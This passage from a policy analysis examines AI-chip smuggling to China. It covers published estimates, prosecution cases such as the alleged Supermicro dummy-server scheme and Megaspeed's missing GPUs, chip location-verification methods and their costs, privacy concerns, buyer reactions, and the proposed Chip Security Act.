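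Server makers have records that could help, since they know which GPUs they put in which machine and often repair them later. Customers of HPE's GreenLake for Locations service enter the addresses of their equipment and name a contact for each device. HPE uses this information to organise deliveries and support, and the service includes a way to confirm that it is still correct. As with Nvidia's compute zones, the customer supplies the address. But customers have more reason to give the correct address here than on an export form, because they want engineers and spare parts to reach the equipment.

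## Would tracking have caught the known smuggling cases?

Published estimates of how many restricted Nvidia chips smugglers have taken into China run from about 25,000 to more than a million. US officials gave the lowest estimate in July 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), which doesn't explain how they reached it. Researchers who have published their methods get much higher numbers.

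Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one such estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They think smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Part of their evidence is 132 listings for export-controlled chips that they found on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged around 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for listings of separate cards, which implies about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and two of them may advertise the same chips.

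*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways, since every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China. For the first estimate, Epoch added up the chips in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, then lowered the total for allegations that may be false and raised it for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents, a unit in which a faster chip counts as more than one H100, and the second gave about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

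| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials, July 2025 | Chips that had reached China | 25,000 | Not given |
| CNAS | Chips in 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Chips through 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

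These estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of dealers. Epoch also had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, which it put at 10 to 80 percent. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list of alleged diversions, and no court has ruled on either.

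Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is what one would expect if exporters were hiding servers from Malaysian customs.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the highest estimate, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing by each chip's rated power. If SemiAnalysis's figure includes power for cooling and networking, the number of chips would be lower.

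Nvidia used to deny that there was a problem. Transformer reported that Huang said in 2025 there was no evidence of any diversion. That December, Nvidia called reports of such schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. It also told Bloomberg that smuggled chips make inefficient data centres because it won't repair or support them. That must reduce their value, but Epoch notes that they can still resell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price.

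On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that he blamed leaks along a vast supply chain. He didn't say how many chips he thought had leaked.

### Dummy servers and the $2.5 billion case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China, as the Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the case does not name Supermicro or any of its other executives, according to Fortune (2026).

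The servers allegedly went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to a company in Southeast Asia. CFO Dive reports that a logistics firm there repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, the full $2.5 billion should not be treated as smuggled, because prosecutors gave a value for only one group of shipments to China, worth at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. At the ratio of chips to dollars on Epoch's list, $510 million would be about 16,000 chips in three weeks, or well over half of what US officials thought had reached China by that July.

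A delay check would have found nothing while the servers were in their boxes. The earliest possible alarm would have come when a chip missed a deadline for its first reply from its approved address, say 30 days after delivery. To meet that deadline, the company would have had to unpack thousands of servers, connect them to power and a network, pass the check and repack them. Prosecutors say the company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying, so this would have been difficult. But $510 million of servers might have left before even a 30-day deadline expired.

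It would also have mattered who received the alert. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts that Supermicro's own compliance team became suspicious, held back shipments and started audits. Liaw and a colleague allegedly got the holds lifted and undermined the review. If an alert about a missing signal had gone only to Supermicro, they could presumably have explained that away too. That would have been harder if the alert had gone straight to Nvidia or BIS.

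To get through the audits, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, then moved them to the dummies. Gizmodo reports that surveillance cameras recorded this.

If the allegation is true, the inspectors checked labels that had been put on dummy servers. An inspector could have exposed the dummies without measuring any distance, by picking 20 servers at random, having them switched on and asking each for an attestation, which a replica can't produce. The choice should be random because a smuggler might keep a few working servers to show inspectors. The case therefore supports attestation during inspections more than it supports remote location checks, though the two would work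 well together.

### False exporters and false destinations

Tracking that starts when a chip is exported depends on someone declaring the export honestly. Alan Hao Hsu of Houston and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. They falsified shipping records. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the operation. Epoch, citing the plea deal, lists 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

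A location check could have caught this only if the seller had also enrolled chips sold inside the United States. Nvidia would then have noticed that a Houston customer's GPUs weren't responding from Texas, or anywhere else. Its new Fleet Intelligence requirement wouldn't have helped, because it applies only to foreign neoclouds. A law that covered only exported chips would have the same gap if it relied on the exporter's papers to identify them.

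The check would have worked much better in a case from Taiwan. Authorities there accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, with Japan as the declared destination, and say 74 of the servers reached China. Tom's Hardware reports that the suspects allegedly used shell companies and forged documents. B300s belong to the Blackwell generation, so Fleet Intelligence can verify their identity. Japan has good networks and no land border with China. If the servers had been due to report from a Japanese data centre, the check would have flagged the 74 as soon as the deadline passed.

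According to Tom's Hardware, though, some of those nine people had links to Nvidia and Supermicro. As in the US case, insiders might have been able to suppress an alarm that went only to their employers.

Less is public about the Singapore servers case. Transformer reports that authorities charged three men with fraud, reportedly over evidence that chips were going from Singapore to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. If the servers were supposed to stay in Singapore, a landmark there could have shown that they weren't responding from nearby, but not that DeepSeek had them.

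### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Bloomberg reported both numbers, and Epoch bases its estimate of 50,000 diverted or missing chips on the difference.

Some of the 50,000 may have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At the Senate hearing, Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

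A location check would have given Nvidia a list of serial numbers in place of this disputed total, showing which chips were reporting from Malaysia, which had never reported, and the date any others stopped. Nvidia could then have asked to see specific machines.

But Nvidia and the US government had reasons to suspect Megaspeed long before the case became a scandal. According to the official timeline in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and made an on-site check with Singaporean authorities in June. That month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, which had blocked some inspections.

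The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. That was 17 months after the on-site check. In November 2025, five months after Nvidia cut Megaspeed off, Huang was still saying publicly that Nvidia had found no diversion. He testified that he learned of the sales ban only "sometime later", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

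Better tracking might have led Nvidia to stop selling earlier, before it had shipped so many GPUs. It wouldn't have shortened the 17 months, because by then the government already had enough evidence to investigate and was deciding what to do.

### A serial number in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia hardware in China by reading loan documents. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a 96 million yuan loan, and the lender's filing included the serial number. Bloomberg looked the number up in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carries the report and adds that another company had described a GB200 server at the same Shanghai data centre, which has ties to Megaspeed.

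Such a rack holds 72 GPUs and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Huang had once said these systems were too big to smuggle.

It is unclear how the rack got to Shanghai, so nobody can say at which step a check would have failed. If its original buyer had been required to report from a data centre outside China, the rack would have been missing from that buyer's list. A landmark probably wouldn't have located the rack in Shanghai, because its new owner had no reason to let the rack respond.

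Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. A register of serial numbers and owners, open to investigators, would have provided the name within minutes. It would have required no new technology in the chip, and it would have been useful even though the rack never sent a signal. Investigators can't often count on this kind of luck, but smuggled hardware can leave a paper trail inside China because lenders and insurers want to know exactly which machine they are covering.

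### Trackers in the boxes

US authorities have a way to follow chips that are switched off. In August 2025, Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they considered likely to be diverted to China (The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Five others in the server trade said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers. BIS is typically involved, and sometimes Homeland Security and the FBI. Nvidia says it doesn't install secret trackers in its products, and Dell says it isn't aware of any such government initiative.

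The trackers are usually in the packaging. Two people in the trade said that in a 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and even inside the servers. The investigators may have expected the smugglers to change the boxes, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did. Some resellers look for the trackers, and another person had seen images and videos of resellers removing them.

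Unlike a delay check, a tracker with its own battery can report from a truck or a warehouse. This matters because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer. A tracker may show the box crossing a border, while a delay check would reveal weeks later that the chips had never been switched on.

Investigators use hidden trackers to build a case against somebody they already suspect, and Reuters couldn't establish how often they do this. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes a broader and more open system, in which exporters would have to use approved carriers, tagged at the point of sale, with digital waybills that are harder to forge than paper ones. The carriers would report to BIS. This would cover the journey to the first buyer, but a buyer who planned to smuggle the chips could wait for the approved carrier to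 leave and then hire another.

Ordinary customs work also catches some shipments. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips worth $13 million, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The exporter had declared the servers, which were bound for another Asian country, as computer components. Customs officers already have the location of a shipment like this, so they only need to identify its contents.

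### Chips that never leave the approved site

Instead of smuggling Nvidia's best chips, a Chinese company can rent them in another country, though the November 2026 rule on remote access now restricts this. A location check won't reveal who is renting the chips.

Companies can use chips in overseas data centres without sending much data over the internet. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in data centres there and planned to take the finished AI models home. Fortune (2025) attributes the story to the Wall Street Journal and says that Malaysia's government was verifying it. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios has said the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI had access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. According to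 MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance also trained models in overseas data centres.

It is hard to tell from a finished model where its developer trained it. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* describes an analysis by Will DePue, who leads a nonprofit research group. DePue studied the weights of several Chinese models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they can show traces of how the developer's chips were set up. He found signs of Blackwell chips in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but the weights would look the same whether the developers used smuggled chips in China or rented ones in Malaysia.

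Nobody has a good figure for how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes it in an estimated total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of AI computing available to China, but names remote access and smuggling as the two main reasons the total is so uncertain. A separate estimate based on demand from Chinese AI models came to nearly the same total but doesn't show how much of the computing was rented.

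Much more computing power is available to rent than has been smuggled, by any estimate. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent. That is nearly 14 times Epoch's central estimate of smuggled computing power. Most of it surely goes to customers outside China, so the 9 million figure is only an upper limit on what Chinese companies rent. But if they rented just 8 percent of it, they would get more computing power that way than Epoch thinks smugglers have supplied.

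Megaspeed may have been part of both trades. Fernholz reports that the company has been central to offshore computing for Chinese customers, through a subsidiary called Speedmatrix. So even if Nvidia had located all 136,000 GPUs in approved data centres, it would have needed Megaspeed's customer records to find out which ones companies in China were using.

### What a missing signal would be worth

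In nearly all of these cases, the warning sign would have been a chip that didn't respond. How suspicious that is depends on how many chips that haven't been smuggled also fail to respond. Suppose a seller tracks a million chips and smugglers have diverted 3 percent of them, which is about the share of the world's AI computing power that Epoch thinks has been smuggled to China. None of those 30,000 chips respond. If 3 percent of the other 970,000 also fail to respond because they are broken, in storage or cut off from the network, that adds about 29,000. An investigator who picked an unresponsive chip at random would then have a roughly even chance of finding a smuggled one.

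A group of chips that fail to report is more informative than a single one. Faults are usually scattered across many customers and end when somebody repairs the machine, while the chips in the Taiwanese case would all have failed to report after going to the same buyer in the same delivery. A fire or a broken cable can also stop a whole site from reporting, but the owner can invite an inspector to see the machines.

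The seller could also act on a missing signal without proof of smuggling. It could keep a new customer's first order small and hold back the next one until the chips had reported for a few months. The buyer in the Supermicro case made its purchases over two years, so if Nvidia and Supermicro had applied this rule, the scheme might have ended after one or two deliveries, even if nobody had recovered any servers.

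This would deter a smuggler who needs to keep buying under the same name more than one who can set up another shell company. At the resale prices Epoch describes, one $20 million delivery could sell for $10 million to $20 million more than its purchase price, before the cost of moving it. That may be enough for someone who expects to disappear. To deter this person, the authorities would have to find and punish them, and a missing signal would only help the authorities learn sooner where to begin. BIS would have to follow up, and Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that it doesn't have enough funding.

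If hardware became harder to get, some of the smugglers' customers would presumably rent computing power abroad instead, as far as the new rule lets them. China would then lose less computing power than the intercepted chips would have provided.

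## What would it cost, and how would buyers react?

Checking the location of sold chips would probably cost very little compared with the chips themselves. Estimates for a delay-based system range from under $1 million over several years to $12.5 million a year, while a single AI chip costs roughly $30,000. Lost sales could cost far more if buyers dislike tracking enough to buy elsewhere. Chip companies warn that tracking could cost too much, but there is little evidence so far that tracking drives buyers away.

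### Comparing the methods

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that could start within about a year. The White House has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this wouldn't fully make up for the agency's lack of resources. They therefore favour methods that use existing technology and that private companies can help carry out. The table combines their comparison with the weaknesses that earlier cases and experiments revealed.

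| Method | Cost | Which chips it covers | When it would reveal a move | How an owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High, and repeated with every visit | Any chip at the site, online or not | At the next visit | Show replicas, or move the chips afterwards |
| Remote video | Lower, with no travel | Any chip that staff can film | At the next call | Stage the scene or generate the video with AI |
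| Sworn statements and inventories | Very low | Any chip, including one in a warehouse | When the owner admits it | Lie |
| Delay-based checks | Low per chip after setup | Chips that are switched on, connected and able to prove their identity | Within hours or days | Extract a chip's key or hack the landmarks |

Inspections are expensive because they take staff time. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) puts the average compensation of a BIS employee working on chip tracking at $240,000 a year. If two such employees can inspect 80 data centres a year between them, their pay comes to $6,000 per visit, or perhaps $10,000 with travel. Inspecting 1,000 data centres twice a year would then cost $20 million, and a smuggler would still have months between visits to move the chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend saving inspections for high-risk exports.

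Independent auditors could do some of this work. BIS would have to accredit them, and no system for that exists yet. If exporters hired the auditors, the cost would move from taxpayers to exporters, who would probably pass it on to buyers.

A sworn statement costs almost nothing, but it depends on the owner telling the truth. If the statement is false, prosecutors can charge somebody for it, which may worry an established company more than a shell company. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking a buyer's declared use against its corporate records and using software to search public filings for hidden owners. These checks can stop a bad sale, but they don't show where the chip is a year later.

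### The Georgetown study

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) apply a stricter standard in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), which requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The study considers five groups of methods: on-site inspections, inspections of chips that owners mail in, video inspections, inventory tools, and technical ways of locating a chip, such as satellite positioning and delay-based checks. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

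Only on-site inspections and delay-based checks meet all four criteria. The other methods aren't secure enough, and some also fail on accuracy or verifiability. According to Nvidia's documentation, the customer enters the location in Fleet Intelligence, so it seems to be one of the inventory tools.

CSET disagrees with Avellar and Grunewald about video. Avellar and Grunewald think a check is worthwhile if it makes cheating more expensive, even if cheating remains possible, and they would use video to follow up on a suspicious delay. CSET asks whether a company could rely on video to satisfy BIS. Video is good enough for deciding whether to send an inspector, but letting a company clear itself with video alone would be risky.

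The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two methods that passed would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks, probably because each extra inspection costs as much as the last, while an extra message to a chip costs almost nothing. A summary on CSET's *export controls* page recommends a delay-based system with a small number of inspections.

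With so many scenarios, the result is unlikely to depend on one particular combination of numbers, but it could still depend on an assumption they all share. For example, if none of them allowed for smugglers who extract a chip's key, we would learn little from the result about how well delay-based checks work against such smugglers. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that delay-based checks have serious limitations.

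The simulation counts detected chips but doesn't measure how much smuggling would be prevented. Feldgoise expects the added expense to deter some smugglers but says nobody can know how many. A detected chip also gives BIS only a lead to investigate.

CSET compared only delay-based checks and inspections, by cost per diverted chip found. Infobae's claim, citing MIT Technology Review, that CSET found signals from the chip to be the cheapest option is therefore a little too broad. Sworn statements are surely cheaper, but they would reveal very few smuggled chips.

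### Under $1 million or $12.5 million a year?

IAPS has given two very different estimates of what a delay-based system would cost. In its 2024 paper, IAPS says a software-only system would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a second IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers, at about $25,000 each per year. That is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers alone.

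The 2024 paper's figure is for setting up and running the whole system, so it should already include some landmarks. Transformer instead presents the first figure as the cost of updating the chips' firmware and the second as the cost of the landmarks, as if they could be added.

The two estimates are probably for different networks. Over four years, $1 million would pay for only ten servers at $25,000 a year each, but IAPS thought that several dozen landmarks would be needed just to show that chips aren't in restricted countries. If half of the $1 million went on 40 landmarks over four years, each could cost about $3,100 a year. This is plausible for a small server rented from a cloud company, but not for a dedicated machine with good physical security.

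The larger network would locate chips more precisely, and dedicated servers might be harder to hack. Transformer notes that the demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used existing Google Cloud servers, which suggests that a verifier could avoid much of the higher cost. A government that only wants to know whether chips in London or Sydney have gone to China could start with the cheaper network. Checking sites near China's borders would require a network closer to the expensive one.

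Either version is cheap compared with the chips. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese institutions bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. That price may include a smuggler's mark-up, so a legitimate buyer might pay less. At $30,000 per chip, $1 million would buy about 33 chips and $12.5 million would buy about 420.

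The cost per chip depends on how many chips share the system. With a million chips, the most expensive version of the landmark network would cost $12.50 per chip each year, or 0.04 percent of the purchase price. With 100,000 chips, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers, it would cost $125 per chip, or 0.4 percent.

### What the estimates leave out

Besides servers, the cost includes writing the software, testing it on every supported chip and fixing it when it breaks. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. IAPS thinks the work could take as little as six months, according to Transformer, whereas major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. Even so, $1 million would pay only about four people for a year at the rate CBO uses for BIS staff, and experienced firmware engineers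 may well cost more.

Covering older chips would add to the cost. The H100 can already prove its identity cryptographically, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use this ability, so Nvidia would have to add and test support for it. The A100, which is older still, might need another method or inspections. Nvidia may be reluctant to spend much on its older products, but smugglers have already moved large numbers of H100s.

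The government would need staff too. CBO expects the Chip Security Act to require the equivalent of 10 full-time employees at BIS, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports for Congress. CBO doesn't list following up on alarms from the chips among their tasks.

Following up on alarms could take more people than everything on CBO's list. Suppose a million chips are spread over 2,000 sites, and each site triggers one alarm a year that a repeat measurement doesn't clear up. If each alarm takes two working days to resolve, that is 4,000 days of work, or about 18 full-time employees. If one alarm in ten also leads to a $10,000 inspection, staff and inspections together come to about $6.4 million a year. Nvidia and its customers might bear much of this. The CAIS Action Fund says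 that under the bill companies would do most of the checking, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

With generous assumptions, the total is still small. The table assumes the larger landmark network and 20 engineers at the same $240,000 a year.

| Item, for a million chips | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 500 landmark servers | $12.5 million |
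| 20 engineers | $4.8 million |
| BIS staff, as CBO estimates | $2.4 million |
| Following up on alarms | $6.4 million |
| Total | $26.1 million |

The estimated cost is about $26 per chip, or less than 0.1 percent of its price. If the true figure were ten times higher, it would still be under one percent. The estimate excludes customers' own costs, such as changing firewalls, explaining failures and hosting inspectors. These would be hardest on small operators, which have fewer chips to spread them over. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that responsible companies would bear most of the burden, including reporting false positives, while sophisticated smugglers would carry on. He is right that responsible companies would do most of the paperwork, because they own most of the chips, but his objection is weaker if their reports help BIS find the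 smuggled ones.

For Nvidia, customers' reactions matter more than the direct cost. Losing one order for 1,000 chips would reduce its revenue by about $30 million, more than the whole system in the table would cost for a year.

### What a location check reveals

A delay-based check gives only a chip's rough location and no access to the data it is processing. But the landmark's operator also learns which chip responded, when, and from which network address. Someone with these records for thousands of chips could work out how large a data centre is, when its owner added capacity, and how long it was offline after a fault. A competitor would want this information, as would an investor betting against the company.

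Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia more than this, including readings of power use and errors. These readings can show how busy a customer's machines are. Nvidia runs its own cloud service, so a neocloud might reasonably hesitate to share so much with it.

For a military customer, a chip's location may be secret. Hoefer warns that tracking could create a global record that reveals sensitive sites, and that it would give attackers a new target. A country-level result would do little to help find a building, but the network addresses used to produce it could reveal more. The CAIS Action Fund says that companies would keep the location data and that US agencies would get no live feed. This is probably more reassuring to an American bank than to a foreign defence ministry, because US courts can order Nvidia, an American company, to hand over records.

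The verifier could reveal much less by reporting only whether a chip has passed. CNAS recommends software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China, without having to prove where it is. In practice, this might work as follows:

1. The owner tells an independent verifier roughly where the chip is, so that the verifier can choose suitable landmarks.
2. The landmarks time the chip's signed replies.
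3. The verifier calculates whether the chip could be in a restricted country.
4. It sends Nvidia or BIS a signed statement with the chip's serial number, the date and the result.
5. It deletes the response times and network addresses after a fixed period, unless the result needs investigating.

The verifier should record a failed check as "location not proven" rather than "in China", because a slow network can cause a failure. It could run the checks at random times, a few days apart, which would reveal less about when the owner switches machines on and off.

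The verifier still has to see the details, so the owner has to trust it. Owners near a border would also give up more privacy for the same one-word result, because their chips would have to show that they are very close to a particular landmark.

### Customers with closed networks

A bank could probably accept delay-based checks if it controlled the connection. It might allow its GPUs to send messages only to a few known addresses, through a gateway that its security staff monitor. The gateway would slow the messages down, though, so GPUs at sites near a border could fail the checks.

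A government agency that keeps its machines offline can't do even this. The CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act would let such sites use periodic on-site audits. An agency might allow an inspector with a security clearance to read the serial numbers and check attestations inside the closed network, then leave with only a signed list. The agency would reveal how many chips it has, but not how it uses them.

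Defence ministries are the hardest customers to track. Many would refuse to let a foreign company's inspectors in, and their rules may also forbid sending a chip out to be checked. The most they would accept may be giving the US government a sworn inventory. CSET wouldn't consider an inventory secure, but the risk is lower when the owner is an allied government that wants to keep buying American weapons.

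Exempting offline sites altogether would be a mistake, because smugglers could then claim to run one. Inspections could be a condition of sale for a private company that says its network is closed. The company could refuse and buy elsewhere, but one with no data centre to show would have trouble meeting the condition.

### China's questions about the H20

The best-known government objection to tracking came from China. In July 2025, its cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules for China. Transformer reports that US tracking legislation appears to have added to the regulator's concerns. Nvidia responded that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors, and explained why it considered both a bad idea.

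Nvidia's answer doesn't rule out delay-based checks, which need neither. But according to Transformer, Nvidia sees backdoors and tracking as the same commercial problem, since either could lose it the trust of foreign customers. Buyers also have some reason to worry that tracking will lead to remote control. Infobae reports that Representative Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

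By August 2026, Nvidia's revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to a company statement cited in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Other causes are at least as likely to explain this as the dispute over tracking. The United States still bans sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that sales of the H20 and the more powerful H200 need case-by-case approval. It also says that China discourages purchases of American AI chips to help its own industry, led by Huawei.

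In 2026, China made official exceptions that let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent use Nvidia's chips. These are three of the country's largest internet companies, so the exceptions would have been odd if the government had believed the chips contained dangerous backdoors. The exceptions fit better with a policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers while giving important companies the hardware they need.

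Chinese institutions also kept buying restricted chips in the months after the questioning. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutes, some reportedly with ties to the defence and intelligence sectors, bought the 56 chips that C4ADS traced. The sample is small and includes only chips that the procurement records explicitly mention. It suggests that these buyers weren't afraid enough of hidden backdoors to avoid Nvidia, but it doesn't show that they would accept location checks, because nobody was checking those chips.

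China's behaviour is also weak evidence of how a neocloud in Malaysia would react. The Chinese government has its own chip industry to promote and is the main target of the US controls. The neocloud mainly wants working chips, and a location check might help it get them.

### Buyers in other regions

In May 2025, the United States made agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that allowed significant exports of advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* says the agreements included strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. This is evidence that some large buyers will accept a good deal of supervision if they can't get the chips otherwise. It is weaker evidence that they would accept remote location checks, which Mondaq doesn't list among the conditions. Both governments also had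 political reasons to want an agreement with Washington.

It will be hard to judge from sales in South-East Asia whether tracking drives away honest customers. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia import far more AI chips than the size of their economies would suggest. He thinks demand has moved to these countries from China. If so, some of the region's buyers are smugglers or rent chips to Chinese companies, and tracking is meant to deter the smugglers. Sales could then fall because smugglers had stopped buying, rather than because honest customers had switched to another supplier.

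This is even harder to judge because the new licence requirement for these countries took effect only eleven days before Nvidia announced its tracking requirement. If sales to the region fall in 2027, the licence requirement may well be the main reason, since it can block a sale altogether.

European buyers may provide a cleaner test, because the new licence requirement doesn't apply to their countries. If Nvidia makes European neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence, it could compare their orders before and after with those of similar American companies, which don't have to install it. It is too early to make this comparison. The results could also be misleading, because Nvidia might choose neoclouds it considers risky, and these could differ from the others in ways besides tracking.

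Most claims about lost sales are predictions. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked Congress to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They said the requirements could cost too much without achieving their aim, and wanted a review of technical feasibility and standards first. Transformer describes a related argument, that foreign governments might distrust tracked chips and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. CSIS also asks whether tracking would erode trust in American technology.

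These predictions are plausible, but the industry groups represent companies that would have to pay for tracking, and Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale when Transformer discussed the argument in 2025. High-end GPUs are in short supply, so a neocloud that refuses tracking may have to wait longer for chips or settle for slower ones, while Nvidia can sell the chips it would have bought to another customer. Nvidia would be at greater risk of losing buyers if the shortage ended or a competitor offered similar chips without location checks. Google and AMD could offer such chips sooner than Huawei, unless the law applied the same requirement to all American chip companies.

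## What does the law require, and what would the Chip Security Act add?

US export law already forbids sending a controlled AI chip to China without a licence, but it generally doesn't require anyone to check where the chip is after delivery. The Chip Security Act would require such checks, though periodic visits might be enough. As of 3 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed.

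### What exporters must already do

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and where the buyer is headquartered. If it needs one, the exporter names the end user and explains what the chips are for in its application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as regular reports. For certain chips bound for China, the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 has its own conditions, including certifications and testing in the United States.

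Even when exporters don't need a licence, they must check customers against the government's lists of restricted companies and look into red flags, such as an order for thousands of GPUs from a new company with no data centre. They may not go ahead with a sale if they know the buyer plans to divert the chips, and they must keep records of each sale for five years.

The rules still apply after a chip leaves the United States. A reseller in Malaysia needs a US licence to send a controlled chip to China, just as Nvidia would. Such a shipment is a re-export under export law, while a change of user or use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. Smuggling is therefore illegal at every step, but BIS depends on the people involved to apply for a licence, which smugglers do not do.

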